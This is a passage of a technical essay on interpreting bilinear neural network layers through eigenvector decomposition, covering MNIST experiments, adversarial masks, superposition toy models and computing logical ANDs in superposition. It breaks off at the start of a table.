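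Models of different widths have less similar eigenvectors than models of the same width. The workshop paper compared models of width 300 with each other and with smaller ones, matching each eigenvector to the most similar one in the other model. Between models of width 300, the top five or so eigenvectors for each digit had matches with a similarity of about 0.9. In models of width 30, the best matches for the top eigenvectors reached only 0.5 to 0.6, though some still looked alike.

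The same workshop model lost less than 1% of its accuracy when reduced to ten eigenvectors per digit, counting positive and negative ones together. The resulting classifier consists of a hundred pictures with one weight each, which a person could look through in a few minutes. The loss shrank roughly exponentially with more eigenvectors. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues report a loss of 0.01% from keeping only a handful, which would be one of the 10,000 test images. The workshop paper's figure is the more cautious estimate.

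*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) compared several gated layers in two-layer networks on the same two datasets. On MNIST, the bilinear and SwiGLU networks both reached 97.8% accuracy, but the bilinear network's loss was about twice as high. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear network reached 84.6% and the SwiGLU network 86.8%. All the networks trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data), and the bilinear network's loss was still falling at the end, so slower learning may explain some of the gap.

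Abohwo and Mosen also proposed a gate that keeps the sign of its input but flattens out for large values. The eigenvectors computed from its weights were close to those of a bilinear layer, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 for the most important ones. But with any such gate, the squared terms no longer add up to the network's score, so the eigenvector images show only approximately what the layer does, and the quality of the approximation has to be tested.

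### What noise and weight decay change

The eigenvectors form clear pictures only when the model is trained with regularization (measures that keep it from fitting chance patterns in its training data). Without regularization, the eigenvectors put large weights on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. This overfitting is visible in the weights without running the model on any test images.

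Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images removed most of the weight on pixels that are almost always dark. Such a weight adds noise on every image but useful information on very few, so training tends to shrink it. Pearce and colleagues trained five models with increasing noise, up to a norm of 1, compared with about 0.3 for an average digit. Test accuracy was 97.6% without noise, 98.1% at the next two levels, then 97.8% and 97.2%. Moderate noise made the model more accurate and easier to read, while heavier noise made the eigenvectors look even more like digits but lowered accuracy.

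Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, has a different effect. It brings the long tail of small eigenvalues close to zero but barely changes the top eigenvectors. The authors tried several other changes as well:

| Change in training | Pictures of the top eigenvectors | Number of important eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the images | Cleaner strokes, fewer stray pixels | Rises |
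| Weight decay | Little change | Falls |
| Shifting images by up to 7 pixels | Smoother, with a pattern repeated at several positions | Rises |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | Little change | Little change |

Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves on the entry for noise in the last column. In the main text they write that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, but in the appendix they found that noise increased the effective number of eigenvalues. They measured this number as (Σ|λ_i|)²/Σλ_i², which is 4 for four equal eigenvalues and 1 if only one is nonzero. Across all the settings they tried, the number ranged up to about 180 out of 512, so the effective rank depends a good deal on how one trains the model.

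The workshop paper also differs on weight decay, reporting that it removed fine-grained speckle from the pictures. Both results may be right for their own settings, since the workshop paper used a narrower model and added noise before every layer. The noise alone raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%.

### A labeling rule in one eigenvector

When a network is trained to classify ordinary digits, nobody knows the correct explanation of it in advance, so a convincing picture is hard to check. Stephen Casper's 2023 challenge offers a test with a known answer. Casper trained a small convolutional network on MNIST images, each given one of two labels by a secret rule, and asked people to find the rule by studying the network.

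Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, worked out the labeling rule, which compares an image with one particular 1 and with the negative of that 1. Images that resemble either of them get one label, and the rest get the other. In the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons, they identified 48 neurons that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing. They reached this explanation by plotting activations on the dataset, generating images that excite each neuron, and using a hint from Casper, which turned out to be the image of the 1 itself. They then replaced neurons' activations with ones from other images that should be equivalent under their explanation, and about 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

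Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model, with biases, on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two scores. The largest eigenvalue was 0.19, and the others were at most 0.04 in magnitude. The top eigenvector, drawn as an image, showed the target 1 in one color and its surroundings in the other. An image close to the target matches the first color and one close to the negative matches the second, so both have a large squared dot product with the eigenvector. This eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. The others seemed to fit quirks of the training data and disappeared with more regularization.

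The result is neat but doesn't solve the original challenge. Casper's network was not analyzed, because it is not bilinear and the method cannot be applied to it. The result shows instead that a bilinear network trained on this rule represents it in a way people can see. With an unknown network, one could train a bilinear copy on its outputs and analyze the copy, but the copy might reach the same answers in a different way. The same objection applies to transcoders.

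The rule also suits a bilinear layer unusually well. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn wrote it in terms of a single number s, the dot product of the image with the target after subtracting ½ from each of the target's pixels. One label applies when s is between −17,305 and −7,762. This is the same as

(s + 12,533.5)² < 4,771.5².

The left side is the square of a linear function of the image plus a constant, so a single bilinear neuron with biases can compute it exactly. This model, unlike the others, benefited greatly from biases, probably because the band is not centered on zero. Pearce and colleagues found that without biases, the model learned quadratic patterns that did not generalize. A rule based on whether a digit contains a closed loop, for example, would have been a harder test.

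### Adversarial masks from the weights

If the eigenvectors drive the predictions, we should be able to use them to fool the model. Pearce and colleagues built masks, fixed patterns that can be added to any image to push the prediction toward a chosen digit. They computed the masks from the weights, without training anything or running the model.

Adding an eigenvector's picture to the image is a poor attack, because the pictures for different eigenvectors overlap and the addition would activate several at once. The attack therefore uses the pseudoinverse of the top ten positive eigenvectors, which gives each one a mask whose dot product with that eigenvector is 1 and with the other nine is 0. For example, if two eigenvectors had the pictures (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the mask for the first would be (1, −0.75). Adding c times the mask to an image changes the chosen term from λ(v·x)² to λ(v·x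 + c)² and leaves the other nine terms unchanged. The mask has to cancel whatever its eigenvector shares with the others, which is why a mask for the digit 3 doesn't look like a 3.

The authors tested masks made from the top three eigenvectors for a digit. These masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and they caused more images to be misclassified as the intended digit, even for a model trained with noise. For a model trained without noise, the authors also built a mask by hand from the overfitted patterns at the edge of the image. It used only pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images, and it was also effective. The eigenvectors are enough to find this weakness, although choosing the pixels requires some knowledge of the data.

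The masks are good evidence that the eigenvectors affect predictions. They are weaker evidence that the method finds attacks better than existing methods do, because the comparison was with shuffled masks rather than standard gradient-based attacks.

### What right angles can hide

Eigenvectors are always at right angles to each other, but the features a network uses need not be. Suppose a score is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, perhaps representing two slanted strokes. The eigenvectors lie along a + b, with eigenvalue 1.5, and a − b, with eigenvalue 0.5, so neither a nor b is an eigenvector. Keeping only the larger term would leave an average of the two strokes, which the network never computed as a single feature.

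Eigendecomposition can completely miss features in superposition. For example, three features might be unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, with an output that sums the squares of their dot products with the input x. For any x in the plane, this sum is 1.5 times the squared length of x. The output's interaction matrix is therefore 1.5 times the identity, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector and nothing in the matrix shows that there were three features. Other outputs that weight the features differently could still reveal them.

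Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality may limit how interpretable the eigenvectors are, especially when many eigenvalues are large, and that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning. In the workshop paper, for example, the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 contains 1s with different slants in its blue and red parts, and it responds to either slant because its dot product with the input is squared. Pearce and colleagues also expected that if each MNIST digit occupied only a quarter of the image, eigenvectors would combine unrelated patterns from all four quarters, since these would never occur together. Language has far more properties that rarely occur together than MNIST does.

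The eigenvectors also depend on how the network scales its embedding. Suppose the embedding doubles x₁ before the AND, and the bilinear layer halves its weights to compensate. The function is the same, but the eigenvectors, translated back to the inputs, are now proportional to (2, 1) and (2, −1) instead of (1, 1) and (1, −1). The number of positive and negative eigenvalues doesn't change. Decomposing the 784 × 784 matrix EᵀQE, which acts on pixels directly, would avoid this dependence. The high similarity between training runs suggests that training produces much the same scaling each time, so the dependence may matter less in practice for MNIST.

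The output side has a similar freedom. The class probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same quadratic function to all ten scores would change every digit's eigenvectors without changing the predictions. In the labeling challenge, the authors avoided this ambiguity by decomposing the difference between the two scores. For the ten digits, they decomposed each score separately, so some of what an eigenvector picture shows could in principle be common to all the digits and therefore irrelevant to the choice between them.

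### When no output direction is given

In a classifier with one bilinear layer, the useful output directions come free: there are ten scores, and everyone knows what they stand for. In the middle of a deep network, nobody has labeled the outputs. For this case, Pearce and colleagues use the higher-order singular value decomposition that Sharkey had suggested. In the MNIST model, one lays out the tensor as a matrix with 10 rows, one for each class, and 512² = 262,144 columns, one for each ordered pair of inputs. An ordinary singular value decomposition then writes it as

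Σ_i σ_i u_i ⊗ Q_i,

where each u_i is an output direction, each Q_i is an interaction matrix, and σ_i measures the importance of the pair. The ⊗ means that every entry of u_i multiplies every entry of Q_i. One can then split each Q_i into eigenvectors as before.

For MNIST, the most important direction separates digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. The second separates digits by whether the top stroke begins or ends on the left or the right. Less important directions seemed meaningful but were harder to describe. The authors concluded that this method was not much more interpretable than analyzing each digit separately, but expected it to be more useful, and to need more computation, with more classes. Its output directions are again at right angles to each other, so they may also mix features.

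Another approach is to work backward from the scores. The workshop paper did this for an MNIST model with two bilinear layers, finding the eigenvectors of the second layer and using each as an output direction for the first. For most digits, the second layer had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one. For the digit 6, the positive one depended on sharp lines specific to a 6, and the negative one partly on vague 6-like shapes. The paper suggests that an image that only resembles a 6 activates the vague shapes, which lowers its score for 6, while a real 6 activates the sharp lines strongly enough to make up for this. This explanation is plausible, but the paper did not test it by intervening in the network. At width 300, the procedure gives up to 300² = 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit, and each further layer multiplies that number by 300.

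Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, got their output directions from a probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's activations. They studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to play a game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The agent's network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. They replaced each ReLU convolution with a product of two convolutions, and the new agent performed about as well as the original in four games. The interaction matrix then describes pairs of values within a small patch, so its eigenvectors are filters, which they call eigenfilters.

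They trained the probe to detect cheese at one position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. They then decomposed the preceding layer toward the probe's most important direction. The top positive eigenfilter responded most strongly at the cheese but also responded to other patterns. The top negative eigenfilter suppressed the responses to those other patterns but not the response to the cheese, so the two together formed a cheese detector.

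The agent played at full strength when they kept only two eigenfilters for each channel (one output of a convolutional layer) throughout the convolutional layers. This test is weaker than it looks, because each channel is a single product of two filters. Like the AND, it has only two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two eigenfilters removes nothing. Their result for the final bilinear layer is more informative. The agent solved nearly all the mazes when they kept just one eigenvector for each action in that layer, although many of the other eigenvalues were sizable.

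Oozeer and colleagues found this network much harder to interpret from its weights alone than the MNIST work might suggest. They usually couldn't tell what an eigenvector was for, even after looking at the inputs that activated it most strongly. An eigenvector in the MNIST model is a pattern over pixels and can be viewed as an image, but one in the middle of the agent's network is a pattern over channels that themselves need explaining.

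## Recovering superposed features with a ReLU and with a product

Features in superposition are hard to find in a bilinear layer's weights, but a network built on products may not superpose features at all. In the usual account of superposition, a ReLU sets small errors to zero, so features can have overlapping directions without adding much error. A product can't remove small errors in the same way. How much that matters depends on the number of features, how often they occur together, and how the layer has to use them.

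### The toy model

The standard toy model, from Elhage and colleagues, is a small network that compresses a list of feature strengths and then tries to restore it. The input x has n entries, one for each feature. A matrix W turns it into a shorter vector h = Wx with m entries, and the output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

In this formula, the columns of W are the features' directions in the compressed space, so this W is a different matrix from the W of a bilinear layer. Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the dot product of directions i and j, and the off-diagonal entries are the interference. Each input feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

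In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues compressed 20 features into five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were usually active, the network represented only the five most important ones, each in its own dimension. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in antipodal pairs, where one feature's direction is the negative of the other's. The more important features did so at higher sparsity.

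With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at exactly ½ over a wide range of sparsity, because nearly all the features were in antipodal pairs. Other common values were ⅔ (three features in a plane), ¾ (four at the corners of a tetrahedron) and ⅖ (five in a pentagon). Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes were probably in part a quirk of the toy model. Several outside researchers reproduced the basic results.

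In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same model with 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active on average. In narrow models, the features split into a group with long vectors and a group with vectors near zero, even though nothing distinguished them in the data. Widening the model moved more features into the first group until all were represented. The width needed to represent all of them grows roughly as k·log(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the average number active. At every width, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

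### What the bias does

Sparse features are rarely active together, so training mostly has to get the inputs with one active feature right. On those inputs, negative dot products cause no error because the ReLU sets them to zero, as with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. Positive dot products cause errors, but a negative bias can cancel them.

For example, when five unit feature vectors form a regular pentagon, each has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero without a bias. Lengthening all five vectors to 1.20 and setting each bias to −0.45 can also remove the interference between neighbors. The table gives the output for the active feature and for each of its neighbors.

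| Strength of the active feature | Its output, no bias | Neighbor, no bias | Its output, with bias | Neighbor, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The bias removes all the interference from a single active feature, but it makes weak features look weaker and erases the weakest. Trained models have a smaller bias, which balances these two effects. Elhage and colleagues found slightly lengthened vectors and a slight negative bias in their pentagons.

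### Two features on one axis

The smallest case for comparing a ReLU with a product has two features in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to compare a ReLU with a linear readout. The last three columns of the table add the quadratic alternatives.

| x₁ | x₂ | h | ReLU(h), ReLU(−h) | h² | h(h + 1)/2 | h(h − 1)/2 |
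|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two ReLUs recover either feature at any strength. A plain square, like any bilinear layer without biases, has the same value at h and −h, so it can't tell the features apart. With biases, one neuron can compute h(h + 1)/2 and another h(h − 1)/2, which recovers both features exactly if they are always 0 or 1. In a transformer, even a layer without biases doesn't lose the sign permanently, because h stays in the residual stream, where a later layer can combine it with h².

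At strength 0.5, the quadratics give 0.375 for the active feature and −0.125 for the inactive one. Other coefficients can reduce the average error. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the features almost never occur together, the best quadratic for the first feature is ⅝h² + ½h, which leaves 1/32 of the feature's variance unexplained, or about 3%. The best linear readout leaves half the variance unexplained, and the ReLU leaves almost none.

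Both methods fail when both features are on, because h is then 0, just as when both are off, and no decoder could do better. Shi and colleagues calculate the total squared error for features that are 0 or 1 and each active with probability p. Sharing the dimension gives an error of 2p², while keeping one feature and always guessing 0 for the other gives p. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. The quadratics with biases make the same errors as the ReLU on such features, so they gain just as much from sharing.

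### Zero at a few points, or over a range

The difference grows with more features. In the pentagon, a decoder that uses only the dot product with one feature's direction has to output zero when that product is 0, 0.31 or −0.81. A quadratic can't be zero at all three points unless it is zero everywhere. But a bilinear layer can use more than one dot product. Let s be the component of h along a feature's direction and t the component at right angles to it. Then (3s² − t² + 2s)/5 equals 1 when only that feature is on, at full strength, and 0 when only one of the other four is. At half strength, the output for the active feature is 0.35, which is closer to the true 0.5 than the ReLU's 0.28, and the outputs for the other features are at most 0.08 in magnitude.

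The trouble starts when two neighboring features are on together. The ReLU with a bias reads both as 1.45 and the other three as 0, so it gets the right pair at somewhat too high a strength. The quadratic reads both as 1.37, but it also reads the feature on the opposite side of the pentagon as 0.92, though that feature is off. The vector h points directly away from this feature, and squaring turns a large negative component into a large positive one. (If the two active features are not neighbors, both decoders fail, because their sum points toward the feature between them.)

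With a sixth direction in the plane, the quadratic could no longer separate the features exactly, even with only one on at a time. In m dimensions, a quadratic that is zero at the origin has m(m + 3)/2 free coefficients, so it can exactly separate at most that many features, which is two in one dimension, five in two, and 131,840 in 512. A ReLU with a bias has no such limit. If the feature vectors all have the same length, each has a larger dot product with itself than with any other, so there is always a threshold between the two values. In practice, crowding the directions raises the threshold, so more of the weak features disappear and more combinations become ambiguous.

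A ReLU can set a whole range of interference to zero because it is flat on one side. A quadratic has no flat region, so it can be zero only at a few chosen values, while interference from several active features of varying strengths takes a continuous range of values. Near zero, h(h + 1)/2 is close to h/2, so it reduces an interference of 0.1 only to about 0.055. A plain square would reduce it to 0.01, but would also reduce a real feature of strength 0.5 to 0.25. Stacking bilinear layers gives higher-degree polynomials, which can approximate a flat region more closely over a limited range, but are never exactly flat.

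A network needs more filtering when its features are more crowded. Shi and colleagues review results on how wide a layer must be to recover every combination of up to k active features. With a single linear map, the width must grow nearly as k², while methods that search for the sparsest explanation need only about k times a logarithm. For 50 active features out of 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the linear map needs a few thousand dimensions and the sparse methods need a few hundred. In a layer wide enough for linear readout, interference is small, so the lack of a flat region may do little harm.

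Networks may also use their nonlinearities differently from how the toy model does. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) suggests that networks could do more if they store features so that a linear readout is already nearly right, and use the nonlinearity only to remove small errors. That would still favor a function with a flat region, but the region would only need to cover small errors around zero.

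### The loss matters too

Whether superposition requires a nonlinearity that filters interference depends partly on how training scores errors. In a LessWrong post, Linda and Phil considered networks that read their features out linearly, with exactly one feature on at a time. For three features in a plane, the best triangular arrangement has a total squared error of ⅓. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third also has an error of ⅓, so training on squared error favors neither. When they instead raised errors to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, trained networks spread their features out in a regular pattern.

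Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, went further and scored only the feature that was supposed to be active, ignoring false readings on the others. A network with no nonlinearity then gave all 100 features a direction in two dimensions, and in one run the correct feature had the highest output for 31 of them. Commenters objected that ignoring false readings makes the task far too easy, and Roe and Goldstein conceded that selecting the target in the loss acts as a hidden nonlinearity. Still, a language model's training doesn't score each internal feature by its squared error, so a bilinear model could superpose features even if its layers are poor at filtering out the resulting interference.

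### Changing the activation in trained models

A few studies have retrained the toy model with other functions in place of the ReLU. In *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, a student project at MIT, Lad and Kostolansky (2023) compared six of them. (SiLU is another name for swish, GeLU is a similar smooth curve, and SoLU multiplies each entry by a softmax over all the entries.)

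| Activation | What the trained models did |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Stored features in antipodal pairs and stayed at ½ dimension per feature over a range of sparsity |
| GeLU, SiLU | Generally stored at most two features per neuron, with one dominating |
| Sigmoid | Overlapped features as soon as the data were at all sparse |
| Tanh | Gave one dimension to each feature it kept, almost like a linear model |
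| SoLU | Overlapped features at every level of sparsity |

The result for tanh fits the argument about flat regions. Tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens only as its output approaches 1 or −1, so it can't map a range of negative inputs to zero. The sigmoid can do this approximately, since its output is close to zero for all large negative inputs. Lad and Kostolansky similarly explain that the features are never negative, so the negative half of tanh's range is useless for predicting them.

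Their figures for the amount of superposition call for some caution. They report nearly 20 features per dimension for the sigmoid and SoLU at high sparsity, but their models have 200 features and 20 dimensions, so a plain count gives at most ten. The measure from the original toy model adds up squared vector lengths, so if they used it unchanged, very long vectors would have inflated the figure. A sigmoid encourages long vectors because its output gets close to 0 or 1 only when its input is large.

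*Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, a later rerun with more activation functions, found that even small changes to the function, such as replacing GeLU with the similar CELU, could greatly change the amount of superposition while hardly changing the loss. If this holds more widely, two architectures with similar losses could still arrange their features very differently.

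None of these studies included a quadratic or a bilinear layer. *Expanding the scope of superposition*, a LessWrong post, describes features mixing in a small network with a bilinear layer, but that network was trained on modular addition rather than on recovering stored features. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how bilinear and ReLU versions of the toy model superpose features when trained on the same data.

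### Sharing capacity under a square

The closest published work is *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Redwood Research and their collaborators. It uses a toy model with a squared activation, mainly because this makes the mathematics tractable. Each neuron squares one linear function of the input, whereas a bilinear neuron multiplies two different ones.

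The task is also different, because the network computes a single number, Σ v_i x_i², instead of recovering each feature. Here v_i is the importance of feature i, and the network has fewer neurons than there are features. If two features have importance 1, a single neuron can compute (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂. The unwanted term 2x₁x₂ is zero unless both features are active, so the answer is exact when only one is active, whatever its strength. No filtering is needed because the features all contribute to the same output and don't have to be separated.

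Scherlis and colleagues measure sharing by capacity, the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²,

where w_i is the direction of feature i. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and each feature in an antipodal pair has ½. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so training has to divide up a fixed budget. At the best solution, either a feature gets nothing, or it gets a full dimension, or it gets a fraction at which a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares.

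Which of these happens depends on the features' kurtosis k, the average of x⁴ when x has mean 0 and variance 1. It is 3 for a normal distribution and larger for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. In this model, features share dimensions only if k is above 3. At or below that, the most important features get a full dimension each and the rest get nothing. Above it, there is a threshold importance λ, which depends on how much capacity is available:

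- A feature more important than λ gets a full dimension.
- A feature with importance between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ gets a fraction.
- A feature less important than that gets nothing.

For example, a feature that is active 5% of the time, with strengths spread evenly between a negative and a positive limit, has a kurtosis of 36. Among features that share a dimension, the most important can then be 17.5 times as important as the least important. With the same kind of distribution, features start to share dimensions once they are active less than 60% of the time, so a squared activation does not prevent superposition.

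In the ReLU toy model, features often form small groups, such as antipodal pairs, that don't interfere with one another, while in the squared model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group. Scherlis and colleagues point out that the large group is worse for interpretability because every neuron responds to many features, whereas with small groups one can choose axes so that each neuron responds to only a few. But their network has only one output, so its neurons can be chosen much more freely than those in a bilinear layer with many outputs.

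They also trained both toy models with three activations: a square, a ReLU and a GeLU. Their own model behaved much the same with all three, with no sharing at mild sparsity and gradual sharing at higher sparsity. But they changed the function to be learned along with the activation, so the square was only trained to compute squares. In the recovery model, the activation seems to matter more. In a comment on Elhage and colleagues' paper, Sachan wrote that its diagrams of when features share dimensions "look quite different depending on the activation function". This comes closest to a trained comparison of a product with a ReLU, and it suggests that the choice of activation matters most when a network has to tell the features apart.

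### Opposite directions of one output vector

An informal argument concerns how a product layer writes features, rather than how it reads stored ones. Each neuron adds its column of P to the output, scaled by the neuron's value. A ReLU neuron's value is never negative, so it can push the output in only one direction along that column, while a bilinear neuron can push in either direction because its value can have either sign. This might lead training to assign each column two features that never occur together, one in each direction.

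Suppose one factor of a neuron's product is positive for French text and negative for German text, and the other is positive whenever the current word is a verb. The neuron then writes "French verb" in one direction and "German verb" in the opposite direction, which would take two neurons in a ReLU layer. The neuron cannot write both features at once, so this works only for features that never occur together. The same argument applies to SwiGLU layers, although there the sign comes almost entirely from the factor without the swish.

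The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. A test would have to train product and ReLU layers on the same data and count how often each represents mutually exclusive features in opposite directions. Finding antipodal features in a bilinear network would not be enough, because ReLU networks produce them too. Elhage and colleagues found that when features never occur together, their toy models tend to give them directions with negative dot products.

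Another drawback is that the next layer, if it is bilinear and has no biases, can't distinguish +p from −p using only the component along p. It can do so by multiplying that component by another one whose sign is known. Most of Pearce and colleagues' models had no biases and performed well, so they either did this or did not rely on such pairs.

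## Computing many ANDs in one layer

Most of the toy models so far only store features and read them back. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, and Elhage and colleagues suggested that it might do this entirely in superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. The scarce resource is then nonlinear units, rather than dimensions as in storage.

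The usual test is to compute the AND of every pair of on/off features when only a few are on at once. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs. A linear function can get within ¼ of the right answer for features a and b, because (a + b)/2 − ¼ equals −¼, ¼ or ¾ when neither, one or both are on. But these estimates are useless for further computation. For example, adding the estimates for ab and cd gives (a + b + c + d)/2 − ½, which is the same for every way of pairing the four inputs.

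### A bilinear layer with random weights

A bilinear layer already multiplies. The unsigned note *Computing ANDs in bilinear layers* starts from the same expansion as Sharkey's, in which every pair of active features contributes the product of their strengths times a fixed vector. If the strengths are 0 or 1, that product is the AND. Features r and s, with directions d_r and d_s, write their AND along

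f_rs = (Wd_r) ⊙ (Vd_s) + (Wd_s) ⊙ (Vd_r).

So each pair gets its own output direction, and the layer computes all the ANDs at once. Reading them is difficult because 50 million directions have to share the space of, say, 1,000 neurons.

We read one AND by taking the dot product of the layer's output with f_rs and dividing by the squared length of f_rs. The pair itself contributes exactly 1 if both features are on, and every other active pair whose direction overlaps with f_rs adds an error. If W and V are random, two such directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, with a random sign. With ℓ active features there are ℓ² ordered pairs. Because random errors add up in proportion to the square root of their number, the total error is about √(ℓ²) × 1/√d = ℓ/√d, or 0.16 for five active features and 1,000 neurons.

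This estimate is roughly right, though slightly too high because it counts each pair twice. For Gaussian weights and orthogonal input features, the typical error, calculated from the variances, is 0.11 if neither feature of the pair is on, 0.13 if one is, and 0.14 if both are. These errors are somewhat smaller than the linear function's ¼ and, unlike it, shrink as the layer gets wider.

Whether an error of 0.11 is small enough depends on how many ANDs the network needs. Suppose we count any value above ½ as on. With five active features, ten ANDs are true. Among the 50 million others, an error of 0.11 would push a few hundred above ½, so a complete list of the ANDs counted as on would be mostly false. A later layer that uses only a few thousand of the ANDs would rarely receive a false positive. Quadrupling the width to 4,000 halves the noise, which practically eliminates these mistakes.

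The note also estimates that the number of ANDs that fit before two of their directions become confusingly similar is exponential in d. At d = 1,000, it puts the chance that two random directions have a similarity above 0.3 at about 10⁻²¹. For two ANDs that share a feature, the same formula gives a higher chance, about 10⁻¹¹, because their directions share a factor and their typical similarity is √2 times larger. Ten thousand features make 5 × 10¹¹ such pairs of ANDs, so we should expect around ten pairs to exceed 0.3. This does little harm, because each would affect only the two ANDs involved.

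The XOR of two features takes little extra computation, since it equals a + b − 2ab. The layer's output also contains a and b, because a feature's product with itself is a² = a. But adding the three noisy readings doubles the error, from 0.16 to about 0.32.

If features have strengths between 0 and 1, the product is no longer a clean AND, because two features at half strength give 0.25. The note suggests using the products as building blocks for other functions. For example, if three pairs write along the same direction, the layer computes a₁a₂ + a₃a₄ + a₅a₆. According to the note, a trained network can also do better than random weights by separating features that often occur together.

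### ReLU layers that do the same

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob and Chan solve the same task with ReLU layers. A simple method uses one neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), for each pair, which takes about 50 million neurons for 10,000 features. Their construction gives each neuron a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1, so its output is positive only when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of a and b, one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are on, these neurons all output at least 1. If only a is on, a neuron outputs 0 unless its subset contains another active feature, which is rare in a wide layer.

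For m features and a fixed error ε, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. The proof uses log⁸ m/ε² neurons, up to a constant factor. For 10,000 features, log⁸ m is about 52 million even before dividing by ε², which is no better than using one neuron per pair. The theorem therefore shows how the number of neurons grows for very large m, but it is little help in understanding layers of realistic size. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the theorem requires about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives the more cautious figure of m^(2/3), which is also how the width grows when many layers are stacked.

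Hänni and colleagues also show that a ReLU layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases computes all the ANDs, with an error of about 1/√d up to logarithmic factors when the number of active features is fixed. To read the AND of two features, one adds the outputs of the neurons on which the features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the rest. This result is more relevant to bilinear layers because its proof is derived from the case where each neuron squares its input. Squaring a weighted sum of features gives a term 2w_k w_l b_k b_l for each pair, so weighting every neuron's output by w_k w_l and summing picks out the AND of b_k and b_l. This is the bilinear construction with V equal to W.

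Another of their constructions computes a chosen list of ANDs, and its error is again the number of active features divided by √d, up to logarithmic factors. These results therefore show no clear advantage for products over ReLUs in how the error scales, but products make the calculation simpler. The product is exactly the AND, so all the error comes from reading it. A random ReLU layer gets the AND right only on average over many neurons.

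An earlier informal write-up by some of the same researchers found a large advantage for squared activations. With squaring, a layer of width d could handle a number of superposed features exponential in √d, while their ReLU construction at the time handled about d^1.5. They did not know whether this gap was real. The result for random ReLU layers closes much of the gap by letting the number of features grow as any fixed power of d.

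Adler and Shavit proved that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing m′ output features takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. For a million ANDs, that is roughly 4,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors. The much smaller numbers above don't contradict this lower bound, because it applies when the parameters have to specify which ANDs to compute. A layer that computes every pair leaves that choice to whatever reads its output. Adler and Shavit's constructions use only ReLUs. They exclude quadratic activations and leave open whether other functions would do better on some problems.

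In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a ReLU layer with a trainable linear read-off learned this task using what the paper calls dense circuits, in which every neuron helps compute every AND. These circuits look more like the random Gaussian layer than the sparse subsets of the first construction.

### Noise in a second layer

A second bilinear layer has to multiply values that already contain errors:

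(a + ε)(b + ε′) = ab + aε′ + bε + εε′.

If both features are off, only εε′ remains, so noise of 0.16 shrinks to 0.026. If a is on, the term aε′ keeps the other value's error at full size. The table compares the product with two ways of computing an AND with ReLUs, using an error of +0.16 in both values. The last column uses two neurons, 3 ReLU(x + y − 4/3) − 3 ReLU(x + y − 5/3), where x and y are the noisy values.

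| a, b | Noisy values | Product | ReLU(x + y − 1) | Two ReLUs with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
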